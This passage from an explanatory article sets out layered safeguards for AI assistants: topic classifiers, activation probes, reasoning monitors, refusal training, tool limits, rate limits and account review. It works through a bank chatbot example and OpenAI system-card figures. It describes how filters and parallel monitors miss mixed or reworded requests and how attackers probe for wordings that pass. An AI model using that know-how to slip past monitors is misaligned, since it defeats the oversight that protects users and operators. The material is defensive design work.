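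The way Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe could help with mixed answers. Their training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose a bank used such labels to train a topic classifier on answers that all begin by explaining a fee, half of which then add a poem. If the classifier had to predict the final label at every token, it would learn to score the fee explanation at about 0.5, although the explanation is allowed. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the error at each token with the formula from the score-weighted mean, applied to the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can score the fee explanation low with little penalty and raise its score when the poem begins. A false alarm in a fully allowed answer gets a high weight, which is appropriate because a single alarm stops the answer. They used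 this method only for harmful content, so a bank would have to test whether it also works for poems.

### Topic classifiers that send a subject to review

An ordinary topic filter sends a message that looks like banking straight to the guarded model. OpenAI instead uses topic classifiers to decide which conversations need closer review. Its system card for ChatGPT agent, a July 2025 report on that product's tests and safeguards, describes a fast classifier that determines whether content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides whether it falls into a dangerous category and should be blocked. The system checks users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the agent's final answers.

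The presence test is the right rule for this kind of first stage. One biology question should be enough to send a conversation to review, no matter how many cooking questions surround it. The cooking questions could still lower the classifier's score, which is a reason to set a low threshold for review.

OpenAI set the threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content and reported these results:

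| Stage | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Sample resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult cases, including attacks an earlier version missed | 83.8% | 64.7% |

About one in four of the items that the topic classifier flags is not about biology, but those items are only passed to the reasoning monitor for a second check. Errors by the reasoning monitor matter more, because it can block an answer. Both stages must flag an item before the system blocks it, so a miss by either one lets the item through. If the errors were independent and both recall figures applied to the same dangerous content, the system would catch about 80% of it (0.960 × 0.838). This is only a rough estimate, because the two tests used different material.

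The model's own refusal training is another layer. In one test, the model responded safely to 87.9% of prompts from biology experts who were trying to get dangerous information. If the monitor missed 20% of these prompts, and its misses were independent of the model's, about 2.4% of the prompts would lead to an unsafe answer that reached the user. If the two layers' misses had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be nearly 9%.

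OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company had extended this design by September 2026. The two stages now cover cybersecurity as well as biological and chemical risks. The first stage has several topic classifiers, some of which read the guarded model's activations. Any one of them can send a conversation to the second stage, where a model trained for the task decides whether a response is too risky and blocks it if so. In offline tests, OpenAI found that this monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5, an earlier model.

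For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's activations for signs that it is about to write something harmful. If they flag an answer, the service pauses it while a separate check examines it. If the flag was false, the answer resumes after a short delay. A bank could treat mixed answers similarly, pausing when the answer seems to leave banking and using a stronger model to check whether it has.

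OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests, and did so separately from training its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". The arithmetic above supports that choice. Separate training doesn't guarantee independent errors, though, and OpenAI would have to test the layers on the same requests and compare their misses to find out how well it worked.

An outside test gives some idea of how the layers perform together. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave a version of Astra with safeguards a set of requests that it thought a model should refuse and another set that it considered harmless:

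| | GPT-5.6 Sol (previous model) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests allowed | 99.0% | 95.3% |

Astra refused more of the harmful requests, but its false-block rate rose from 1% to 4.7%. SecureBio chose the test cases, so OpenAI's policy may allow some of the 17% of harmful requests that Astra still answered. The test also counted evasive answers as refusals.

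A service can reduce the harm from false blocks by offering users another way to get an answer. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could easily resend a blocked request to a less capable model. Similarly, a bank could send a blocked mixed message to a small model that can answer only from the fee schedule. The customer would learn the cost of the transfer, and the bank wouldn't have to rely on that model's ability to decline requests for poems.

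A bank could also filter messages in two stages. A small topic filter would send anything doubtful to a larger model, which would check whether the customer asks for anything besides banking help. If the first stage sent on 97% of mixed messages and the second blocked 95% of those, the bank would block about 92% of all mixed messages, roughly the share that Uber's single filter blocked. The second stage would therefore mainly reduce false blocks. Only the doubtful messages would wait for the larger model.

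### Safeguards that do not classify text

Refusal training changes the guarded model, so the model can give the fee and decline the poem in one answer. But developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a poem is harmless. To decline it, the model has to follow the bank's instructions, and the open-weight models that Lei and colleagues tested refused only about 70% of plainly off-topic questions.

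This layer can also change a lot when the operator switches models. On a set of attacks meant to extract seriously dangerous biological information, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% and Astra refused 98.2%. OpenAI had designed the attacks to defeat its earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score is far lower than it would be on ordinary traffic. Half of the attacks came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes Astra's score more convincing. A bank should repeat its tests of mixed messages whenever it updates the guarded model.

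Limits on tools and data work even if every classifier fails. If the bank's assistant can look up balances but has no tool for changing payment details, it can't carry out a request to redirect the rent. The bank should also let the assistant read only the customer's own records, so that if she asks for her balance and someone else's, it can reveal only hers.

Monitoring an agent's actions is a weaker substitute. OpenAI runs a monitor on Astra that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs in parallel with the agent. A bank can avoid that delay by requiring the customer to approve each payment on a separate screen before the tool runs.

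Permissions can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI lets verified security workers use Astra for tasks that it blocks for others. On tasks that require the model to show that a software flaw can be exploited, verified access raised the completion rate from 2.4% to 92%. A bank might likewise let its staff ask about internal procedures that customers may not see. The same message can contain both allowed and disallowed questions for one user and be fully allowed for another, so a filter that reads only the text can't always label it correctly.

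A rate limit doesn't stop the first mixed message, but it slows down someone searching for a wording that works. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of getting past the filter, limiting someone to ten attempts instead of 50 reduces the chance of at least one success from 64% to 18%. Someone with five accounts can still make 50 attempts, so the limit works better on a service that requires customers to log in.

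Reviewing accounts can reveal a pattern that no single message shows. Suppose the bank reviews any account with at least three blocks in 20 messages. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate messages, independently, only about one ordinary customer in 1,000 will be reviewed. Someone who sends 20 mixed messages to a filter that blocks 92% of them will almost certainly be reviewed. In practice, the review will include more ordinary customers, because a person who often mentions her daughter's music course may trigger the same false block each time. The bank should therefore have a person read the messages before it restricts the account.

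Account review also misses what the filter misses if it counts only blocked messages. A filter that applies the presence test passes every mixed message, so an account that sends only mixed messages would have no blocks on record. The bank could find such accounts by running a slower, more accurate classifier on a sample of the messages that passed.

OpenAI uses account review partly because a person can combine steps that are each permitted into something harmful, across several sessions or accounts. Depending on the case, it may apply stricter settings, withdraw access to certain capabilities or ban the account. Companies that build on its models can attach an identifier for each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole company. OpenAI acknowledges that account enforcement is imprecise and may affect people doing valuable defensive work.

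The remaining layer is repairing the system after successful attacks. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI set up a team to collect reports of such attacks from social media, a paid bug-reporting programme and its own traffic. The team checks whether it can reproduce an attack, fixes the system, updates the tests and decides whether to retrain the model. Vassilev recommends a similar process.

If the bank discovers that its filter passes the message containing the fee question and the poem request, it should add that message to its tests, along with variations on other subjects and legitimate messages that ask two banking questions. It should rerun all the tests whenever it changes the filter, the instructions or the guarded model. Fixing the filter doesn't undo actions the assistant has already taken, so if the assistant has redirected a customer's rent, the bank also needs a record of the change and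 a way to reverse it before the payment goes out.
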